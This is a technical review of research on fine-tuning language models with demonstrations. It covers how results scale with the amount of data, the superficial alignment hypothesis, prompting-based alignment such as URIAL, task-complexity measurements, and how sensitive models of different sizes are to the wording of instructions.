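In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the kind of demonstration fixed while varying the number. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write out reasoning and an answer for each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers were correct, but the researchers accepted this because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

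In the comparison with other models of the same size, larger datasets still give better results. "Budget forcing" makes the model think longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
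| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on the first thousand examples raised the AIME score by 23 points, and the model trained on 800 times as many scored another 23 points higher. On MATH, where scores are close to the maximum, all the fine-tuned models score about the same, so a study that used only this test would have found that performance levels off at a thousand examples. The differences between models can't be credited to quantity alone, because Bespoke-32B and the R1 model learned from a different teacher than s1, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

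The strongest evidence for large reasoning datasets comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than a thousand controlled experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average scores in math and code rose clearly as the data grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, while the trend in science was less regular. The researchers then built a set of 1.2 million examples, and training on it raised the model's average over 12 tests from 24.0 to 55.3. When they fine-tuned the same model on other datasets, their own data gave better results across dataset sizes than LIMO's data or an improved version of s1's.

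The project's successive 7-billion-parameter models show that the method of building the data mattered too:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The last step added only about a fifth more data but gained 14.6 points on AIME 2025. The researchers had also changed the question sources, the filtering and the teacher. Their best teacher was QwQ-32B, although it scored lower on average than DeepSeek-R1, their previous teacher.

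Model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A model with 32 billion parameters probably has more reasoning ability than one with 7 billion for a thousand examples to bring out. Both projects also started from already instruction-tuned Qwen models, so their counts leave out the demonstrations used in Qwen's post-training.

### Results for specialized tasks

Recent work on narrower tasks mostly finds that performance keeps improving with more demonstrations, but more slowly. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on telecommunications problems after supervised fine-tuning on 924 examples, 71.4% after about 9,238, and 77.1% after 92,380. If P is the score and D is the number of examples, fitting P = a · D^(1/b) to the first tenfold step gives a b of about 16, and fitting it to the second gives about 30. A single power law does not fit both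 steps, as expected if accuracy is approaching a ceiling.

For coding agents, *SWE-Master* (2026) describes roughly logarithmic growth. The share of software issues the agent resolved rose from 6.2% with no demonstrations to 57.8% with 60,000, but the gains began to level off after 48,000. The agent also needed fewer steps per issue, about 94 instead of 115.

More data can also make results worse. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning examples did best on most tests with 4,000 or 8,000 examples and declined at 10,000. The AIME 2025 score fell from 35.3% to 30.0%, a drop of fewer than two problems out of 30 that could be noise. When the training included recoveries from mistakes, scores on most tests kept improving up to 10,000 examples.

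*PhysFieldBench* (2026) tests whether models that accept images can interpret physical fields. Fine-tuning on 900 examples gave a score of only 4.06 on a scale adjusted for guessing, but 2,250 examples raised it to 45.90. Doubling the data to 4,500 examples improved the score on the kinds of task in the training data from 52.59 to 58.15, but lowered it on held-out tasks from 25.83 to 16.17. The average over all tasks still rose slightly, which hid this loss.

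### What counts as more data

The effect of enlarging a dataset depends on which examples are added. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a varied, mixed-quality set of reasoning examples barely changed average accuracy and lowered math accuracy by 4.92%. Adding high-quality examples that made the dataset only 0.4% larger improved average accuracy.

Adding more answers to existing questions can improve performance as much as adding new questions. Guha and colleagues compared science datasets of equal size and found that 16 answers to each question worked at least as well as one answer each to 16 times as many questions, with average scores of 36.2 and 35.0 respectively. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports that, for coding agents, adding prompts and adding solutions to the same prompts led to similar gains.

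Even repeating identical examples can help. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on long reasoning demonstrations, keeping the number of training updates the same. Training for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat a single epoch on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on AIME and GPQA, with no additional forgetting. Repetition stopped helping once the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, and the researchers suggest stopping training at that point.

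The larger set might have done best with several epochs, so the result doesn't show that 400 examples are better than 51,200. But it does make studies that vary the number of examples harder to interpret. Raghavendra and colleagues trained for three epochs at every size, with smaller batches for smaller datasets. Their settings imply about 150 updates on 100 math problems and about 1,400 on 7,500. Some of the growth in their curves may therefore come from longer training instead of new examples. Separating the two would require training on each dataset until repetition stopped helping, and then comparing the scores.

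## Why a little training makes a model respond to stated instructions

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why LIMA succeeded with a thousand demonstrations. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with a user. If this is right, a model should still follow instructions when researchers remove much of what fine-tuning seems to need. Researchers have tried leaving out the instructions, the variety of tasks and even the training itself, and the models nearly always still followed instructions to some extent, though less well.

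### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank, a method they call response tuning. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of response y given instruction x, whereas response tuning raises only p(y) because its training data doesn't pair responses with instructions.

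The researchers then gave the models new instructions from AlpacaEval. A judge model compared each answer with one from the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's full pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of the comparisons and response-tuned OLMo 7B won 43.7%. Without any training, the two models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

Some of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found 99 such responses among the 1,030 and had GPT-4 rewrite them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate barely changed, at 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template were another possible hint, but replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

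An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with human raters. Three students judged responses to 805 instructions, both separately and in pairs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training data | Acceptable, trained on pairs | Acceptable, trained on responses only | Raters prefer pairs | Tie | Raters prefer responses only |
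|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 99% | 97% | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| Dolly | 96% | 87% | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| LIMA | 93% | 87% | 13% | 82% | 5% |

Raters accepted only about 5% of the untrained model's responses. When GPT-4 had to pick a winner, with no ties allowed, it chose the response-tuned models about 40% of the time, close to Hewitt and colleagues' figure. The human raters' ties suggest that many of those choices reflected small differences. An and colleagues found that when the model trained on pairs did better, it had often used a format that suited the instruction better.

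Neither kind of training made the model more capable. On grade-school math problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the Llama model scored 55.7 before fine-tuning, 50.6 after training on LIMA with the instructions, and 49.3 after training on LIMA without them.

Including instructions in the training data matters more when the model has to decide whether to answer at all. An and colleagues added refusals of dangerous requests to LIMA's responses and trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on them. Each refusal explained the policy behind it, so it still gave some indication of what the user had asked for. With 100 added refusals, the model trained on instruction-response pairs refused 71% of harmful test requests and the response-tuned model refused 47%. With 500, the figures were 80% and 72%. The response-tuned model also refused slightly more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, 20%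 compared with 16%.

### How a base model can match responses to instructions

Response tuning could work only if the base model already had some idea of which response goes with which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by taking two instructions with their responses, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and checking whether

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x)

The inequality can hold even if both probabilities are tiny and the model would never write either response. The base Llama model ranked the correct response higher 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version and 50% for guessing. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before fine-tuning and 74.3% after. Fine-tuning on pairs did not improve the models' ability to rank the correct response higher.

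An invented example shows how training on responses alone could be enough to make a model follow instructions. Suppose a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe. It assigns a weight of 1,000 to continuing with more requests, 10 to a proper recipe and 1 to a good answer about something else, such as the rules of kickball. Training on responses multiplies the weight of anything that reads like a helpful answer by 10,000. The weights become 1,000 for more requests, 100,000 for the recipe and 10,000 for the kickball answer. The recipe is now by far the most likely continuation, even though training multiplied its weight by the same factor as the kickball answer's.

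An and colleagues suggest that base models learn these pairings from pages such as question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange. Models could also learn them from instruction data deliberately added to pretraining, and nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama. The OLMo developers say they did not intentionally include any such data in the version tested, and its results are about the same as Llama's.

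### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows a model a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed that range too by fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs from a single task. One dataset contained only poems, each paired with an instruction to write a poem with its title. The table gives win rates against the same model fine-tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
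|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Grade-school math | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained on a single task, such as writing poetry, still gave ordinary answers to most requests, with small traces of the training data. When asked how US states got their names, a recipe-trained model began with a hyphen, as its recipes did, and then listed states with explanations. The math-trained model often ended ordinary answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training solutions did. It used the full layout of those solutions only when the request closely resembled a math problem.

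Models trained on chess were the exception, answering nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happens because most games start with one of a few moves, so the model learns to assign very high probability to those moves at the start of a response. The chess data also differs from the other training data because its prompts give only the two players' ratings, with no instructions in words, and its responses contain no sentences.

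A win rate of 23% is far from equal quality and well below the 43% from response tuning, so training on a range of good answers helps a great deal. The narrow training mainly teaches the model that an answer should follow the request, and much of the rest comes from the base model.

### Three hand-written rules

If such different kinds of training all produce some instruction-following, the change they make to the model's predictions may be simple. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how many predictions change. They had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token, given the request and the chat model's answer up to that point. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most often were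 stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of refusals. The two models differed most at the start of a response.

This method favors the base model because the base model always continues from the chat model's opening words. Changes can also be hard to find even when there are few of them. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Finding the other 5%, and better moves to replace them, could still require a strong player.

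To test whether the changes are simple, they wrote an adapter by hand for Llama 2 7B and combined it with the base model's predictions:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score s, which multiplies its weight by eˢ relative to a token with a score of zero. There are three rules:

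- **Stop eventually.** The score of the end-of-response token rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens.
- **Adjust 15 tokens.** The word "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model tended to use them in mistaken refusals. Symbols from the chat template get −4, while line breaks, list markers and the exclamation mark get +1.
- **Avoid repetition.** Every token already in the response gets −1.5, which cuts its weight to about a fifth.

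After 50 tokens, for instance, the end token's score is 3, which multiplies its weight by about 20. If the base model gave stopping a 5% chance at that point, this rule alone would raise that chance to 51%.

The adapted model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-trained model, about the same as the best narrow training achieved for Llama. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule and 16.3% without the 15 adjustments. None of the rules refers to the content of the instruction, so the ability to answer on topic must have come from the base model.

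The result also shows that this level of instruction-following is modest. Two of the three rules only prevent rambling and repetition, faults that often make untrained models lose comparisons. The researchers printed three of the adapted model's answers without picking the best ones, and considered only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

### Examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues did not change the model at all. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges before the user's request. This text is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request. The sample answers deliberately use a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary.

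GPT models rated the responses from 1 to 5. URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's average from 2.90 to 4.33, compared with 4.47 for Meta's chat version. With Mistral 7B, URIAL scored 4.63 and the developer's fine-tuned version scored 4.44. The style of the sample exchanges was important, as plain ones raised Llama 2 7B only to 3.18. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require fine-tuning.

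*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reported less favorable results from a wider test. It used MT-Bench, which asks a follow-up question after each request and scores answers from 1 to 10. The table compares base models using URIAL with their developers' fine-tuned versions.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Fine-tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Fine-tuned, follow-up |
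|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, URIAL gave better first answers than the fine-tuned versions only for the first two of these models, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. URIAL's follow-up answers were worse for every model, partly because its examples contain only single exchanges. Adding a second exchange to each of the three examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Many of the fine-tuned versions had also been trained on rewards, so the table overstates the advantage of training on demonstrations over prompting.

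Some of URIAL's success came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalized repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. In the experiment with hand-written rules, preventing repetition also made a base model look much better at following instructions.

Zhao and colleagues also changed what the examples contained. Showing only the answers worked almost as well as showing whole exchanges, with first-answer scores of 6.94 and 6.99 for Mistral. An and colleagues got the same result with their own version of URIAL. But pairing each question with the answer to a different question lowered the score to 5.04. A base model apparently matches answers to requests by default, but will copy a wrong pairing if the prompt demonstrates one.

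The fairest way to compare prompting and fine-tuning is to use the same examples for both. On first answers, Mistral did about equally well with either method up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompting result. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though each training example was a single exchange. Adding more examples to the prompt made the follow-up answers worse. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model something more general than the pattern it picks up from a prompt.

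### Measuring how much information is missing

These experiments count different things, such as examples, rules and prompt tokens, so it is hard to say which comes closest to showing that fine-tuning adds little. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts them on one scale by counting bits.

They define a task T as a collection of inputs, each with a probability, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

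C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The weights do not count towards the length. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems would probably be very long, because it would have to include everything needed to understand English and work out the steps. With a good model, it might need only a few examples to put in the prompt. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is how much information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

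No method can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs that work and used the length of the shortest one for each score as an upper bound on the minimum. Some programs stored a prompt, others stored demonstrations and fine-tuned the model on them, and others stored the weights of an adapter. The researchers compressed the stored text using the model, so that a text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The French translation in the earlier worked example, which had a probability of 0.2% before training, would take about 9 bits. The length includes the program's code but not standard software libraries or computing time.

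Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were usually prompting programs, whose code takes 3,704 bits. If this was one, the examples that gave the model information about math took only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

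### What post-training changes

Taking the same measurement before and after post-training gives a precise sense in which a model becomes more specifiable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this with IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) to reach its best score of 68.5%. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference to the score.

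These lengths count only the program, which is what someone has to add to get the model to act on the request as well as it can. They exclude the request, which is part of the input. Post-training made the program about 2,500 times shorter because the model's weights now contain most of what the program had to supply before.

A short program could consist of adapter weights that nobody can read, so it isn't necessarily a short description in words. But if a description is enough to produce the behavior, the task's complexity is at most the length of that description plus a little code. A model can therefore be specified in a few words only if the task's complexity is low, though low complexity doesn't guarantee it.

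The size of the reduction is uncertain because both figures are upper bounds, and someone may find a much shorter program for the pretrained model. The post-training data also included practice for both IFEval and GSM8K, so some of the reduction probably comes from training on the tested tasks.

Demonstrations also don't account for the whole difference between the two versions. Post-training included training on rewards as well as supervised fine-tuning, and the "pretrained" version came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before 150 billion tokens of midtraining that included instruction data.

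### Whether better reasoning is new learning

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, argue that the hypothesis holds for style and safety but not for reasoning. They call a change superficial if it affects only the last step of the model's computation. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a vector h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for each possible next token:

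scores = W h

Chen and colleagues left everything that produces h unchanged in the base Llama 2 models and trained only a correction to W, to match the predictions of Meta's chat versions as closely as possible. The correction could change which words the model chose but not how it processed the question.

| Model | Math problems solved (GSM8K) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
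| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B, chat version | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B, chat version | 32.4% | 71% |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat versions' gain in math and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the gain in safety, as harmful and toxic responses fell to zero.

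One problem shows the remaining gap in math. A customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The base model ignored the quantities and added up the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it set out the correct steps but gave the total as $894. The chat version wrote nearly the same steps and gave the correct total, $694. For the first digit of the total, the most likely token was 8 in the original base model and 6 in the chat version. In a comparison like Lin and colleagues', this difference counts as only one changed token, although it determines whether the answer is right.

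Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to the output layer. Changing only this layer is also an inefficient way to adapt a model. In Llama 2 7B, the layer's matrix W has about 131 million entries, so at 16 bits each the correction takes some 2 billion bits. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with their others. If changing W fails to recover a skill, the base model may still have it. A short prompt changes h, and can bring out abilities that changing W cannot.

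A separate objection comes from the scaling results, where reasoning errors fell steadily. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded from this that fine-tuning teaches more than style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the hypothesis has to name a performance level, since a task can be simple at one level and complex at a higher one. For example, Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a 545-byte program, but its best result of about 78.4% took 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as much information. Much larger programs brought no substantial improvement.

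This reply reconciles the two sets of results, but it also weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high its score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Without those thresholds, no single experiment can refute the claim, and the question becomes how superficial adaptation is for each task.

The researchers' own measurements also suggest that some later gains are new learning. The best program they found for the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, solved 58.4% of GSM8K problems, even though they tried fine-tuning all the model's weights on 395,000 examples. The post-trained version reached 82.8%. The model trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between these two versions, so the gain may not come from post-training, but nothing the researchers tried could produce the gain from the earlier weights.

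### Evidence from inside the model

Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly reuses features a model already has, but direct evidence is limited. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next, before and after fine-tuning. Chopra trained a separate copy of the model on each task, using 2,000 examples each for logical inference, grade-school math and refusing harmful requests, and 50 for using software tools.

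Chopra measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It stayed at 0.96 or above in all the layers tested, so at first almost nothing seemed to have changed.

Chopra then used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as list formatting or refusal phrases. The similarity between the active features before and after training was much lower, especially near the output. After training on logical inference, it was 0.87 in layer 7 and 0.56 in layer 22, out of 26 layers.

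The two measurements are compatible. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees between the vectors. Because a feature becomes active only when its signal passes a threshold, a rotation this small can switch many weak features on or off while the strongest ones stay much the same.

This only partly supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing features. The autoencoders had learned their dictionaries from the model before fine-tuning, so they could describe changes only in terms of old features. A new feature would appear as a mixture of old ones or not at all. The dictionaries may also fit the fine-tuned model less well, which would exaggerate the differences.

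Chopra also found that each kind of training disturbed features with no apparent connection to the task, including some for very specific trivia. So fine-tuning seems to change more than the task requires, which might help explain why models forget facts. But the results may not carry over to the first round of instruction fine-tuning, because the starting model had already learned to follow instructions and each copy then trained on only one task.

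## Whether more capable base models are easier to steer

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining has already put into a model, a more capable base model should be easier to steer. The argument has four steps:

1. A more capable model has learned more of the things an instruction can refer to, such as legal prose or the layout of a JSON file.
2. It is better at working out what an instruction leaves unsaid.
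3. Its answers depend less on how someone happens to word the instruction.
4. It therefore needs fewer demonstrations and shorter instructions to reach a given behavior.

Researchers have measured the effect of wording most directly, and have tested in a few settings whether models can work out unstated wishes. Claims about what a model represents and how little training it needs are mostly inferred.

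There is good evidence that models represent instructions internally, though not that larger models represent more of them. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, ran models on the same requests with and without an added instruction, such as an instruction to answer in JSON. They then averaged the difference in the models' activations:

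v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation vector at the last token of request i, and xᵢ⁺ is the vector for the same request with the instruction added. When a scaled copy of v was added while the model wrote, about 30% of its answers followed a formatting instruction that was not in the prompt, compared with about 10% by accident. The vector for JSON raised the scores of tokens such as curly brackets. Vectors computed from fine-tuned Gemma 2 models also worked in the base versions, so the base models could already use the same information. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test for a trend with model size.

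Llama 3 70B did better at math after 100 examples than Llama 3 8B did after 1,000, which gives some support to the conclusion about training. FLAN's gains on held-out tasks appeared only in its larger models, but other model families did not show this threshold. A better test would measure task complexity, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, in base models that differ only in size.

### The same prompt at different sizes

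Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave the same prompt to base models that ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and shared the same design and pretraining data. The prompt was their set of fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words long, which two of the researchers wrote and did not tune.

The main test had about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse response, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behavior. Larger models picked the better response more often even without the prompt, partly because the questions also tested knowledge. The prompt raised scores and made them improve faster with model size. It also helped on harmlessness, although none of its fourteen example conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The larger models seem to have inferred a general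 character from the examples, which supports the claim about unstated wishes.

On programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confuses small models.

A larger base model can behave worse by default and still respond better to instructions, as happened with toxic language. Without a prompt telling them how to behave, larger models wrote more toxic continuations. With the prompt, toxicity fell, and when the opening text was itself toxic, it fell more for larger models.

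The researchers also trained the effect of the prompt into the models' parameters, using a method they call context distillation:

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

The original model p₀ is given the prompt C before each text X, and the new model p_θ is trained to make the same predictions from X alone. On many tests the new model did about as well as the prompted one, but people who chatted with both chose the prompted one about 53% of the time.

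Those raters made about 6,000 comparisons. The models' ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were equally good and suspect that hurried raters could not tell them apart. If so, human preference ratings can level off even when models are still improving.

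The effect of written rules also differs between small and large models. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, wrote 144 rules for four kinds of language task, including one that typos in a question don't affect its answer. They added the rules to prompts for Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models, and for two chat models. The rules lowered the average scores of the three smallest Flan-T5 models, with 80 to 780 million parameters, and raised those of models with 3 billion or more, though no model improved on every task.

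The researchers then removed the rule that applied to each test case and kept the others. The larger models still improved on some of these cases. For instance, a set of rules might state that names of people and places don't affect whether a sentence is positive, but leave out names of companies. A model that infers that names in general don't matter would handle companies correctly too. These results concern the use of long instructions, so they don't show whether larger models can manage with short ones.

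### Sensitivity to wording

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on ranking search results. Each model read a query, a passage and an instruction to judge whether the passage answered the query. GPT-5.5 drafted ten wordings of the instruction, all for the same judgment, and Choi checked them and revised them where necessary. Choi scored the rankings from each wording with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten highest-ranked passages are in the best possible order, and measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the ten scores.

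| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.375 | 0.638 | 0.710 |
| Lowest and highest score | 0.200–0.475 | 0.568–0.691 | 0.689–0.727 |
| Spread before fine-tuning | 0.0905 | 0.0332 | 0.0126 |
| Spread after fine-tuning with a short instruction | 0.0265 | 0.0143 | 0.0086 |
| Spread after fine-tuning with a detailed instruction | 0.0299 | 0.0152 | 0.0189 |

Before fine-tuning, the spread in the largest model was about a seventh of that in the smallest. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples greatly reduced the spread in the two smaller models, but the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model still varied more than the 8-billion-parameter model did before fine-tuning. The changes in the largest model were too small to distinguish from zero.

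Two of the wordings also give some evidence on whether better models can manage with shorter instructions. One was a single question followed by the two permitted answers, and the other explained the same task over several sentences. The smallest model scored 0.200 with the short version and 0.415 with the long one, while the largest scored 0.702 and 0.719. As expected, the longer version helped the largest model less, but this is only one pair of instructions.

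The test covered only one narrow task, and all ten instructions asked for the same thing, so a model that ignored the instruction and always judged relevance would have had a spread of zero. The test therefore measures stability, which is necessary for steerability but not sufficient. The "before" models had also already been instruction fine-tuned, so the trend may reflect how well that training worked at each size as well as the base models themselves.

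The measured spread also depends on how the model's answers are obtained. On a shopping task, Choi found that fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's spread from 0.0121 to as much as 0.0171 when the model wrote its answers, but hardly changed it when a program compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Average accuracy was about the same with both methods. Differences of a few thousandths therefore mean little, but the drop across model sizes is much larger.

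*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also found that sensitivity to prompts fell with size within each model series on ARC, a set of school science questions. Adding worked examples reduced sensitivity too, with a large drop from the first example alone. Earlier, Askell and colleagues wrote several versions of many test questions but dropped the extra versions because they rarely confused large models.

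A prompt's wording can still matter more than the model's size. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) calculates that Llama 3 8B would gain 21.1% if someone always chose the best paraphrase of each prompt, putting it well ahead of the 70B model. Choosing the best paraphrase requires already knowing the right answers, but the calculation shows that a smaller model may have abilities that an ordinary instruction fails to bring out. Most of the successful paraphrases were no closer to the training data than the original prompts were, so familiar phrasing does not explain the gains.

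### How researchers test compliance

Most tests of instruction-following use constraints that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as writing only in lowercase or mentioning a keyword a set number of times. The program doesn't check the quality of the content, which separates compliance from knowledge but means a useless answer can pass.

Developers can train for such a short list. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and did worse on new ones. Their benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 unfamiliar constraints to requests taken from real conversations. For example, a response may have to avoid consecutive words that start with the same letter. The researchers acknowledge that checkable constraints can seem contrived, and that many things users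 ask for can't be checked automatically.

Requests often contain several constraints at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined between one and twelve constraints from a pool of 36 and tested 15 models. If a model meets each of k constraints with probability p, and failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability

P(all k) = pᵏ

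If failures are independent, a model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time would satisfy eight together only 43% of the time. At 99% per constraint, it would do so 92% of the time. A modest improvement on single constraints can therefore make a large difference to complex requests.

In the experiment, failures were nearly independent, and each added constraint made the others slightly harder to meet. The average success rate per constraint followed 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of constraints. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Added constraints lowered success about twice as much for constraints on structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, as for those on word choice. Asking models to plan first did not help. Letting them correct their answers or try five times helped them handle only one or two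 more constraints.

*ConInstruct* (2025) adds conflicting constraints to otherwise workable requests, so no response can satisfy them all. When there were only a few conflicts, the models mostly wrote a response that met some of the constraints. A compliance rate doesn't show whether they met the right ones, because that depends on which constraints the user cared about more.

### Scores by size and by generation

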